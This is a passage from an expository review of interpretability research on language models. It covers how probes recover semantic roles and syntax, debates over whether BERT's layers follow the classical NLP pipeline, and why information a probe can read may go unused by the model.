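The first experiment measured overall similarity, which can hide a difference in roles just as it can hide a difference between word senses. Suppose a sentence vector had only two numbers. The first is 3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one. The second is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is. The base sentence is (3, 1), its reversal is (3, −1) and its passive is (−3, 1). The base sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the reversal and −0.8 with the passive. Syntax dominates the similarity score, but a probe could still identify the agent from the second number.

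That explanation does not cover the second experiment, in which the classifiers could pick out useful units. But they had to decide whether two sentences matched, while Tenney's probe had to name a role. In the same invented code, subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's gives a role difference of 0 when the roles match and either 2 or −2 when they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2. Unless the order of subtraction was consistent, a linear classifier could therefore miss roles that a linear probe for the agent would find. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers could also miss roles encoded nonlinearly.

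The two studies also probed different vectors. Edge probes used those of the verb and the participant, while Denning and colleagues used one vector for the whole sentence. A transformer does not need to collect all the roles in one vector, because later tokens can attend directly to the verb and the nouns. The successful attention classifier also used links between individual words.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested three much newer decoders, Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, on reversible sentences. They paired nouns such as "doctor" and "nurse", and used actives, passives and other constructions to balance each noun's role against its position. A linear probe on the final token of the sentence identified the role of a chosen noun with 97.5 to 98.9% accuracy within noun pairs. A single vector can therefore contain role information, even when the participants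 are interchangeable. But accuracy at the final token fell to 28.3%, well below chance, on a noun pair the probe had not been trained on.

They attribute the below-chance score to their test setup. Part of the problem may be that the final token does not indicate which noun the probe should report on. For a familiar pair, the probe can learn one direction for "the doctor did it" and the opposite one for "the nurse did it", but these directions need not show whether a driver or a passenger did it. Probes on the noun's own token avoid this ambiguity, and they scored 59.4 to 64.4% on new pairs. These scores are better than they look, because in a decoder the hidden state for "doctor" is the same in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". If half of the chosen nouns come first, even a perfect probe would get only about 75% on actives and passives. The probes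 also had only two noun pairs to learn from in the main experiment.

Accuracy was low in Denning's second experiment, which tested familiar nouns in unfamiliar structures. Dawlah's probes did very well with familiar nouns and constructions but poorly with unfamiliar nouns. Both results suggest that the role information in a sentence's last vector depends on the particular words and structures, and that a general signal for "agent" is weak or hard for a linear classifier to find.

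The newer models could usually identify the agent when asked. Dawlah and colleagues added "Who treated someone?" and the beginning of an answer after a sentence, then compared the probabilities of the two nouns. Accuracy on this type of question was 79% for Qwen, 88% for the smaller Gemma and 99% for the larger one, which had also been trained to follow instructions. In one example, "lawyer" got 91% of the probability after "The lawyer treated the doctor" but 73% after the passive, "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". Because the question comes after the sentence, the model can attend to the nouns when it answers and doesn't need to have encoded the roles at the full stop.

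### Circuits and words for roles

In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) looked for the components that process roles in three Pythia models and a Llama model, each with at most about a billion weights. They compared prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a destination like "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument like "truck". They then estimated how much each connection between attention heads and feed-forward blocks contributed to the right prediction. In the largest Pythia model, the full circuits had only 31 to 36 components, and 20 components accounted for 89 to 92% of the estimated effect. The most important components overlapped by 24 to 51% between pairs of models.

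The eight roles in that study include instrument, beneficiary, location and time, but not agent or patient. The prepositions "to" and "with" also largely indicate which role comes next. The circuits remained robust when Aljaafari and colleagues reworded the phrases for location and instrument, so they do not depend on one preposition. However, the test never required a model to identify which of two people acted on the other.

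Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for semantic roles without training a probe. They used computer-generated sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", with similar numbers of actives and passives, and replaced the names at random. They applied the model's output step to earlier layers' hidden states at the position just before each name, and recorded the probabilities of the words "agent", "recipient" and "theme" (here, the thing sold). In Llama 3, "agent" almost always had the highest probability, whatever the correct role. After they subtracted each word's average probability in each layer, the word for the correct role had the highest value. They did not find this in Llama 2.

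Names give no clue about plausibility, so this is a better test than ordinary text. But the researchers take the measurement before the model has processed the name, so the result shows that the hidden state reflects the kind of participant that should come next, not that the model has attached a role to Eleanor. In a second test, Wu and colleagues compared sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning. Most of the models' vectors for a sentence were closer to the correct description than to one with the two names swapped. Roles can therefore affect overall similarity when the competing descriptions contain the same words, even though syntax had the larger effect in Denning's comparison.

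Output words may be a poor guide to where models store role information. Dawlah and colleagues isolated the part of each hidden state most closely tied to particular output words. Probes using only that part identified roles within noun pairs 57 to 59% of the time, slightly worse than probes using a random part of the same size. Probes using the rest of the hidden state scored 95 to 98%.

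## Whether layers follow the order of linguistic analysis

Probes recover syntactic trees best from BERT's middle layers but identify word senses best from its last layer. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) proposed a general order behind such differences. Before neural networks became standard, language software usually ran several programs in sequence. One labelled each word's part of speech, the next used those labels to build a syntax tree, and later ones classified names, assigned semantic roles and worked out which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). In "The bats chased the climber until she reached the car", a coreference program should link "she" to "the climber". Tenney and colleagues report that BERT's layers represent these properties in the same order, with parts of speech lowest, followed by syntax, names, semantic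 roles and coreference.

This claim is about averages over many sentences in one family of models. Tenney and colleagues used two measures, but neither directly tests the much stronger claim that BERT works like the older software, with each analysis using the results of the one before.

### Two measures of depth

Both measures use edge probes, which label spans of a sentence from the frozen vectors inside them. One measure gives the probe a weighted mixture of all the layers for each token $i$:

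$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Layer 0 holds the input vectors, which don't yet reflect context. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. Training adjusts the weights together with the rest of the probe, so a large weight suggests that the probe finds that layer useful. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

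$$C = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell.$$

The other measure, cumulative scoring, asks how many layers the probe needs. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, giving each one a mixture of layers 0 to $\ell$ only. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement over the probe that stops one layer earlier, $\Delta_\ell = \text{score}_\ell - \text{score}_{\ell-1}$, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

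$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

This is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts to label an example correctly. It leaves out examples that the probe can label from the input vectors and those it never gets right.

The two measures can put the same properties in opposite orders. The table gives invented results for a model with four layers.

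| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of name, cumulative score | 60 | 80 | 84 | 88 | 90 |
| Types of name, mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Syntactic links, cumulative score | 60 | 66 | 84 | 88 | 90 |
| Syntactic links, mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Names come before syntactic links when ranked by expected layer (1.6 against 2.07), but after them when ranked by centre of gravity (3.15 against 2.15). The expected layer for names is calculated from gains of 20, 4, 4 and 2 at layers 1 to 4, which gives (1×20 + 2×4 + 3×4 + 4×2) / 30 = 1.6.

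Both results are correct. "London" is a place in almost any sentence, so a probe can label it correctly with very little context, and most of the gain comes at layer 1. "Washington" might be a person, a city or a government, and the context needed to tell which may not be readable until layer 4. If layer 4 still contains what the probe needs to label "London", a probe with access to every layer can put most of its weight on layer 4.

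The larger BERT, which has 24 layers, showed a similar gap. For many tasks the biggest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to probes guessing many labels from shallow statistics. Where the weights were highly concentrated, they tended to peak at or just after the last layer that improved the score. Both measures still put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, dependency links, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT gave the same general order, with each property at about the same depth relative to the top of the network.

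Some properties have no clear place in the order. For proto-role properties and the relation between two nouns, the mixing weights were close to uniform and the gains came gradually across nearly all layers. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12, so a value near 12 could mean that a property is concentrated in the middle of the network or spread evenly. Syntactic properties were more concentrated than semantic ones. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents the semantic properties poorly or whether such information is harder to localise in general.

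### Individual sentences

Layers follow this order on average, but not for every sentence. Tenney and colleagues looked for sentences with labels that were ambiguous to the probes, because most labels are too easy to predict to be informative. For instance, probes on the input vectors already labeled 89% of parts of speech correctly.

Tenney and colleagues give an example that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat" and "toronto" is a sports team. In the smaller BERT, the probe for types of name first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched to the correct label, organisation, across layers 3 to 7. The probe for semantic roles had labelled it as the patient by layer 2 or 3, so the role came before the type of name, the reverse of the usual order. The order was as usual in "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network.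 The probes reclassified "today" as part of a proper name in layers 3 to 5 and as part of an organisation in layers 4 to 5, then labelled the network as the agent in layers 6 to 9.

Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information. The timing in the Toronto example is consistent with this but doesn't show that the semantic role caused the revision, because the word "playoffs" could have directly changed the type assigned to the name.

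### "Peaks at", "first decodable at" and "computed at"

Suppose a property has a baseline score of 70, and separate probes on layers 1 to 4 score 91, 95, 96 and 93. The property is first decodable at layer 1, and its score peaks at layer 3. These scores are as compatible with layer 1 doing all of the analysis as with layer 3 doing it, though people often credit the layer with the highest score. Each transformer layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so a result from layer 1 can remain available in later layers, and layers 2 and 3 may only make it easier for a linear probe to read.

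A property is not necessarily computed at the first layer where a probe can decode it. At layer 0, before BERT has analysed the sentence, a probe can read 89% of parts of speech using only memorised labels for individual words. A more powerful probe or a lower threshold for success could also make a property decodable at an earlier layer without any change in the model.

The expected layer comes closest to measuring where a property first becomes decodable, averaged over examples. The centre of gravity is more closely related to where a property peaks, though a layer's weight also depends on the information in the other layers. To find out where a network computes a property, researchers have to change its components or hidden states and observe the effects in later layers. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that observing a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used".

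### Distance between words

Semantic tasks might need deeper layers because they are semantic, or because they involve words that are further apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the first word to the last word that the label concerns. For a name, this is the length of the name. For a semantic role, it is the length of the text that covers both the verb and the participant.

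In the smaller BERT, the expected layers for dependency links, semantic roles, noun relations and coreference rose when the test data included examples with longer contexts. A task's position in the order therefore depends partly on how many long examples its dataset contains.

This can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that the expected layer for short examples is 3 for dependency links and 4 for names, and that for long examples it is 6 for links and 7 for names. Links come one layer earlier in both cases. But if 80% of the links are long and only 10% of the names are, the overall averages are

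$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 7 = 4.3,$$

so links now seem to come later. These numbers are invented, but Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Dependency links had a lower expected layer than names in every range of context lengths, yet came out higher when all the links were at least nine words long and all the names were in the range of three to five.

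A fairer comparison imposes the same mix of lengths on both tasks. If $E_1(c)$ and $E_2(c)$ are the expected layers for examples of length $c$, and $P_1(c)$ is the share of such examples in the first task's data, the adjusted difference is

$$\sum_c \big(E_2(c) - E_1(c)\big)\,P_1(c).$$

In the invented example, names come exactly one layer after links under any mix the two share. In BERT, the adjustment made one gap between tasks more than 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers, and shrank another by 86%. It also reversed the order of some pairs of tasks.

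Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing a separate mix of lengths for each task. One ranking puts semantic roles before names and noun relations, and proto-role properties after coreference. However, the 196 are only about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, and many of them need very unusual datasets. The result weakens claims about the order of neighbouring tasks more than the claim that there is an overall order.

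Other researchers have questioned how neat the stages are. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch model and a multilingual one, and found that even the information for part-of-speech tagging was spread over different parts of the network. They suggest combining layers instead of picking the one with the best overall score, since each layer has different strengths.

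Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the earlier evidence and argued that it does not establish a clear separation between layers. They accept that BERT's internal organisation reflects linguistic structure, but not that depth best explains it. Their probe, GridLoc, takes into account a token's position in the sentence, the stage of training and the random seed as well as the layer. A curve averaged over all tokens in a dataset cannot show differences by position, and a gap of one layer between two tasks means little if another random seed would close it.

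### From phrases to whole trees

A pipeline could also exist within syntax. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to test whether small phrases become readable before the sentence's overall structure. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small structures are "the concert" and "a major stir", and the large structure consists of the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir". At each layer, the method measures the share of each structure's links that the probe recovers.

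The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence types, the large structure had the highest expected layer, so BERT's trees seem to emerge from the bottom up. But in GPT-2, the small and large structures had similar expected layers, so this order does not hold for all transformers.

Distance could explain at least part of the BERT result. An article is usually next to its noun or one word away, while a subject and its verb can be further apart. The study did not compare links of equal length, and it notes that clues from word meaning may affect the probe.

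*Derivational Probing* then relates this timing to BERT's behaviour. The researchers gave BERT 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked which version it gave a higher probability. The smaller BERT chose correctly in 984 pairs and the larger one in 983. In the smaller model's failures, the large structure tended to emerge too early, before the subject phrase was complete, while in the larger model's failures it tended to emerge late. The study suggests that there is a best time to connect the subject with the verb, but the evidence is only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, with opposite patterns, and the timing may not have caused the errors.

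### Inflection and word identity in newer models

Most work on the pipeline used BERT and other early models. Li and Subramani, whose probes for inflection and dictionary forms were discussed earlier, also compared layers in much newer models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their linear probes on English, from the first layer measured to the last.

| Model and property | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
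|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Smaller BERT, dictionary form | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, dictionary form | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Linear probes can recover a word's inflection at every layer, but accuracy on its dictionary form falls with depth, more steeply in BERT than in Llama. The drop was largest in Turkish, where average accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these constrain which word forms can appear, and that they keep less of the current word's identity as its vector takes in more context.

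These results fit a loose version of the pipeline, in which the earliest layers stay closest to individual words. They are weak evidence about the order of later stages, because a probe can detect inflection from an ending such as "-ed" before the model has analyzed any context. As with ELMo, the layer with the highest accuracy is not the most selective. In the smaller BERT, accuracy on inflection is highest halfway through the layers, but selectivity rises from 35 points in the first layer to 61 in the last.

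Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection inside the model, a kind of intervention known as steering. To change "jumped" to an "-ing" form, for example, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states for past tense and "-ing" forms and added it to the hidden state for "jumped". They counted the change as successful if the probe then labelled the word as an "-ing" form.

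The paper relates steering to the variation in each layer's hidden states. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions account for nearly all the variation because a few units take enormous values. These values reach about 8,000 in a small Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Probes still read inflection accurately in these compressed layers because they can rely on directions in which the hidden states vary little. However, steering becomes less effective there, according to the paper's abstract.

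The detailed results don't clearly show that this information is readable but hard to manipulate. In most models, steering changed the probe's label 98 to 100% of the time at every depth. The one marked drop was in DeBERTa-v3-Large, about three quarters of the way up, and the paper lists that model among those that compress gradually. The paper also measured success by the probe's own label, and moving a vector towards the average "-ing" form will tend to change the label of a classifier trained to recognise "-ing" forms. Li and Subramani did not test whether steering changed the words the models wrote, so even the successful cases don't show that the models use this information.

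### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) provides the best evidence that meaning comes after simpler properties in a recent large model. It compares matched sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion weights, instead of training a probe for each layer. Each of about 2,000 sentences had an English paraphrase and a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

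To compare two matched sets $A$ and $B$, they found each sentence's nearest neighbour within its own set and checked whether the partners of those two sentences were also close in the other set. If $r_i^B$ is the partner's rank in $B$, counting from the nearest, and $r_i^A$ is the same in the other direction, then for $N$ pairs the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i r_i^B + \sum_i r_i^A\Big).$$

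If the two sets have nothing in common, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the similarity is 0. If all the nearest neighbours match, the similarity is close to 1.

When the researchers concatenated the vectors of a sentence's last six tokens, the similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 in every layer. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and clearly lower again only in the last. Two smaller models gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma 3 the similarity between paraphrases became high earlier and then dipped.

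Acevedo and colleagues think this partly confirms the pipeline. The late rise of meaning fits it, and so does the persistence of syntax, since a pipeline need not discard its earlier results. But "syntax" here means a sequence of parts of speech. A model can get most of that from the individual words and their order, as BERT's input vectors show, so high similarity in DeepSeek's first layers is not evidence that those layers already represent which word depends on which.

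They next tried to separate syntax from meaning. Averaging the vectors of sentences with the same parts of speech gives a syntactic centroid, in which the differences in meaning largely cancel out. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six other languages gives a semantic centroid, which can't depend on English wording. They then removed the part of each sentence's vector that lies along one of these centroids. Removing meaning left the similarity between syntax twins largely intact, but removing syntax clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. This may be because meaning partly depends on structure, such as where a noun stands relative to the verb.

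A different test did not show this dependence. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and checked how often the sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The table gives the best result from any layer.

| Vectors | Parts of speech correct (%) | Paraphrase in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 | 85 |
| Without semantic centroid | 85 | 66 |
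| Without syntactic centroid | 10 | 90 |

Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find, perhaps because sentences with the same structure but different meanings were no longer so similar. Syntax and meaning are therefore partly separable in DeepSeek's vectors, but which depends more on the other varies with the test. Even together, the centroids account for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the middle layers.

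The same order appears during training. In the decoder Pythia 6.9B, syntactic centroids accounted for up to half of the squared length very early, while the share for semantic centroids grew later. Li and Subramani likewise found that inflection was already highly decodable at the earliest stages they tested in Pythia and OLMo 2.

### How much of the pipeline survives

The evidence for the proposed order is strongest at its two ends. Probes can read properties of single words from the first layers, and information that depends on combining many words tends to become readable later, in BERT and in some much newer decoders. The order of the stages in between is less certain, because the positions of syntactic links, names and some semantic properties can change with the mix of short and long examples. Much of the order may therefore reflect how much context a task needs, rather than whether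 linguists classify it as syntax or semantics.

None of this evidence shows that a model uses one analysis to compute the next. Researchers could test this by erasing part-of-speech information in an early layer, running the remaining layers, and checking whether a probe can still recover the syntax tree from a later one. Acevedo and colleagues removed syntax only from vectors they had already collected, so DeepSeek's later layers had run with that information intact.

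## Why readable information may go unused

Probes can recover much of a sentence's syntax, word senses and semantic roles from hidden states, so it is tempting to conclude that models rely on this information when they produce text. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A probe recovers a property P, such as whether the subject is plural, from the hidden state.
2. So the hidden state carries information about P.
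3. So the model represents P.
4. So the model uses P to produce its output.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if the probe also does well on new sentences. The argument fails at a later step, and which one depends on what "represents" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and sorts the uses into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could read, which researchers often test with a linear probe. At the third, the state must causally affect what the system does.

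If "represents" is read at the first level, step 3 follows from step 2, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. At the third level, step 4 follows from step 3, but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. The argument seems to work only if "represents" changes meaning between steps. Reading it at the second level doesn't make the argument valid, because information in a convenient format can still have no effect on the output.

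### A number the output ignores

Suppose a small network has to choose between "chase" and "chases", and its last hidden state has two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second, $h_2$, gives the same information about the noun closest to the verb. The network calculates the log-odds of "chase" over "chases" as

$$0 \times h_1 + 4 \times h_2.$$

After "The bats near the cave", the hidden state is (1, −1). A linear probe can read the subject's number from $h_1$ without error. But the network multiplies $h_1$ by zero, so it gives "chases" 98% of the probability shared between "chase" and "chases". Changing $h_1$ from 1 to −1 would not change these probabilities.

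In many English sentences the subject is also the closest noun to the verb, so this network would often choose the right verb. A researcher who saw perfect probe accuracy and mostly good grammar might conclude that the grammar is good because the network uses the information the probe found. To find the mistake, she would have to change $h_1$ or test sentences in which the subject and the closest noun differ in number.

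A transformer could easily contain unused information of this kind, since what one layer adds to a vector can remain there after it has stopped affecting anything. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in a real model. When the model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, or 37 times the chance rate. On trials it gets right, the model may still use the information that the probe reads.

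A model can also depend on vectors from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

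### A probe that reads a correlated property

In a second kind of failure, the probe scores well by using a different property, Q, that usually occurs with P. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a noun's hidden state encodes whether the noun is the agent (P), but the state encodes only whether the noun comes before the verb (Q). Her test set has 95 active sentences and 5 passives, and she picks one of the two nouns in each sentence at random. The probe learns to label a noun as the agent if it comes before the verb. It classifies the noun correctly in every active sentence and incorrectly in every passive, so it scores 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

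The usual checks would not detect the problem. The probe would score the same on new sentences with the same mix of actives and passives. Selectivity would also be high, because the probe couldn't memorise arbitrary word labels from a hidden state that doesn't identify its word.

The hidden state does carry information about agents, so step 2 of the argument holds. Knowing a noun's position reduces the uncertainty about whether it is the agent from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. But this is only because passives are rare in this test set. If half the sentences were passive, the same probe would score 50%. All five of its errors are on passives, which suggests that it relies on position, since random noise would have caused errors in both constructions.

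Linguistic properties are often correlated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech could succeed by detecting frequency instead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also warns that conclusions about grammatical categories can mislead if researchers don't control for correlated features. The best remedy is to test sentences in which the correlation doesn't hold, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did by swapping subjects and objects.

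### Properties a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help them with their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected about 70,000 sentence pairs, from a collection of almost 400,000, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this set, so it could not help a network choose between the three answers. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large random samples.

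They then probed each network's sentence vectors for the property. Chance accuracy was 50%. Words that give away the property never appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so the probe couldn't rely on memorising them. The table shows the results for a network that reads the sentence in both directions and averages its word vectors.

| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Probe accuracy, property held constant (%) |
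|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Probing accuracy was almost the same whether or not the networks were trained on a task that the property could help with. Much of the information came from the networks' initial static word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 64%, which was still above chance and about the same in both kinds of training.

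The selection was imperfect because it relied on an automatic parser whose tense labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this weakness. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well while encoding less about the "c", which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

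The result shows that finding a property in a hidden state is not evidence that the network needed it. It doesn't suggest that language models don't use tense, because these were older networks, not transformers, and they had a narrow task. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so tense and number will be useful to it somewhere. But even a model that needs the subject's number to choose a verb may not need that information at the layer and token where a probe finds it.

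### Do better probe scores mean better grammar?

If probes measured the syntax that models use, models with higher probe scores might also make better grammatical choices. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 32 open models of up to eight billion weights, including encoders, decoders and models that combine the two. They used BLiMP, a set of 67 English test suites covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Each suite has 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

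They trained three probes to recover dependency trees. The first was the structural probe, and the second was a variant that can only rotate the hidden states and rescale each axis. The third, the head-word probe, identifies the word each word depends on, so it also recovers the direction of the links. To reduce the influence of word meaning, the researchers subtracted each word's input vector from its later hidden states. They chose the best layer for each model, except that the rotating probe reused the structural probe's layer.

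Some models may have better hidden states in general, which would raise both scores without any connection between them. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe with no syntactic task. It predicts the distance between two words with the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of static word vectors.

They then fitted a straight line predicting each model's BLiMP accuracy $y$ from its probe score $x$:

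$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the gain in accuracy for each extra point of probe score, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation between models the line explains. It can fall slightly below zero when the line explains nothing.

| Probe | Slope | Adjusted R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Rotating | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
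| Head-word | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.165 |

The structural probe explained about 5% of the variation, and the control probe did nearly as well without measuring syntax. After correction for multiple tests, the structural and rotating probes predicted only one of the 13 individual phenomena, the agreement between words like "themselves" and the noun they refer to. The control probe also predicted one, irregular word forms, so an isolated success is weak evidence for a link between a probe and a grammatical skill. For subject-verb agreement, all three syntax probes had slightly negative slopes.

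A score for the whole tree includes many links that don't matter to the choice, so Agarwal and colleagues next looked at the critical link in four difficult suites. In the example above, this is the link between "prints" and "aggravate". For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the link and whether the model passed. In three of the four suites, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models.

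Match rates in that range, near the 50% expected from coin tosses, show that the probe can't stand in for the test. They don't show that the two are unrelated, because the match rate also depends on how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the probe finds the link in 90 of 100 sentences and the model passes 50 pairs. Even if the model passes only when the probe finds the link, the outcomes match in just 60 cases: the 50 passes and the 10 sentences where both fail.

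### Does a weak correlation show that models ignore syntax?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probe scores don't predict grammatical performance and that behavioural tests remain the gold standard. This is good advice for anyone ranking models by their grammar, but the statistics don't rule out a connection. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with only 32 models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.35 to be significant. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time.

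A correlation of zero between probe scores and accuracy across models would not show that each model doesn't use the information. Three models could all choose verbs by using the link between subject and verb, and drop to 50% accuracy without it. They might get 81%, 80% and 81% of the pairs right, while a probe finds the link in 60%, 70% and 80% of sentences because a linear map can read it more easily in some models than in others. The correlation would then be exactly zero, although every model depends on the link. A strong correlation would not show that the models use the information either, since larger models might score higher on both measures for separate reasons.

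Comparisons between sentences in the same model are more relevant. Agarwal and colleagues compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs a model passed and from pairs it failed. Only 8 of the 67 suites had a significantly higher average score for the passed pairs in at least five models. This is some evidence against the idea that models use the structure these probes recover. But most links in a sentence are irrelevant to the verb, and a model may find a link that the probe misses, since probes often miss links between words that are far apart. Agarwal and colleagues point out that they made no causal interventions.

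A more direct test compares the parts of a hidden state that the probe uses with the parts that affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The components most closely aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's behaviour. Removing the shared components flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for components aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. In this model, then, the probe picked up some of what drives the output, along with much that hardly affects it. Because truth is not a syntactic property, the proportions could be different for agreement.

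A model's hidden states may also contain grammatical information that its output doesn't fully reflect. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared probes of hidden states with sentence probabilities on BLiMP. Probabilities were generally better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but on some test suites the probes did better in nearly all models. The mismatch need not be a fault in the models, because probabilities also reflect how likely people are to say a sentence.

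### The evidence across 337 articles

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntax in transformer language models. Of 147 studies that used probing, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues note that this figure may be inflated because researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, but they still conclude that the models encode a substantial amount of syntax.

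The success rate of probing barely varied between grammatical phenomena, but the models' accuracy on BLiMP varied more. Median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers and the rules on which noun a pronoun can refer to. If probe results reflected how well models can apply a rule, probing should have failed more often for the phenomena on which the models were less accurate. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further support for Agarwal's conclusion.

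The comparison is rough because the review classed each probing study as a success, mixed result or failure, based on what its researchers reported, whereas BLiMP gives a percentage. A probe that scored 95% on agreement and one that scored 75% on quantifiers could both have counted as successes.

The review also shows why it is still unclear, for much of syntax, whether models use the information they encode. Graichen and colleagues found that 81% of the methods were purely observational, meaning researchers recorded hidden states or outputs without changing anything inside the model. The evidence is also narrow, since BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results and 69% of the articles deal only with English. Researchers seem to have become more cautious about probing. The number of probing studies on BERT-type models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critical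 review came out.

### When a readable state counts as a representation

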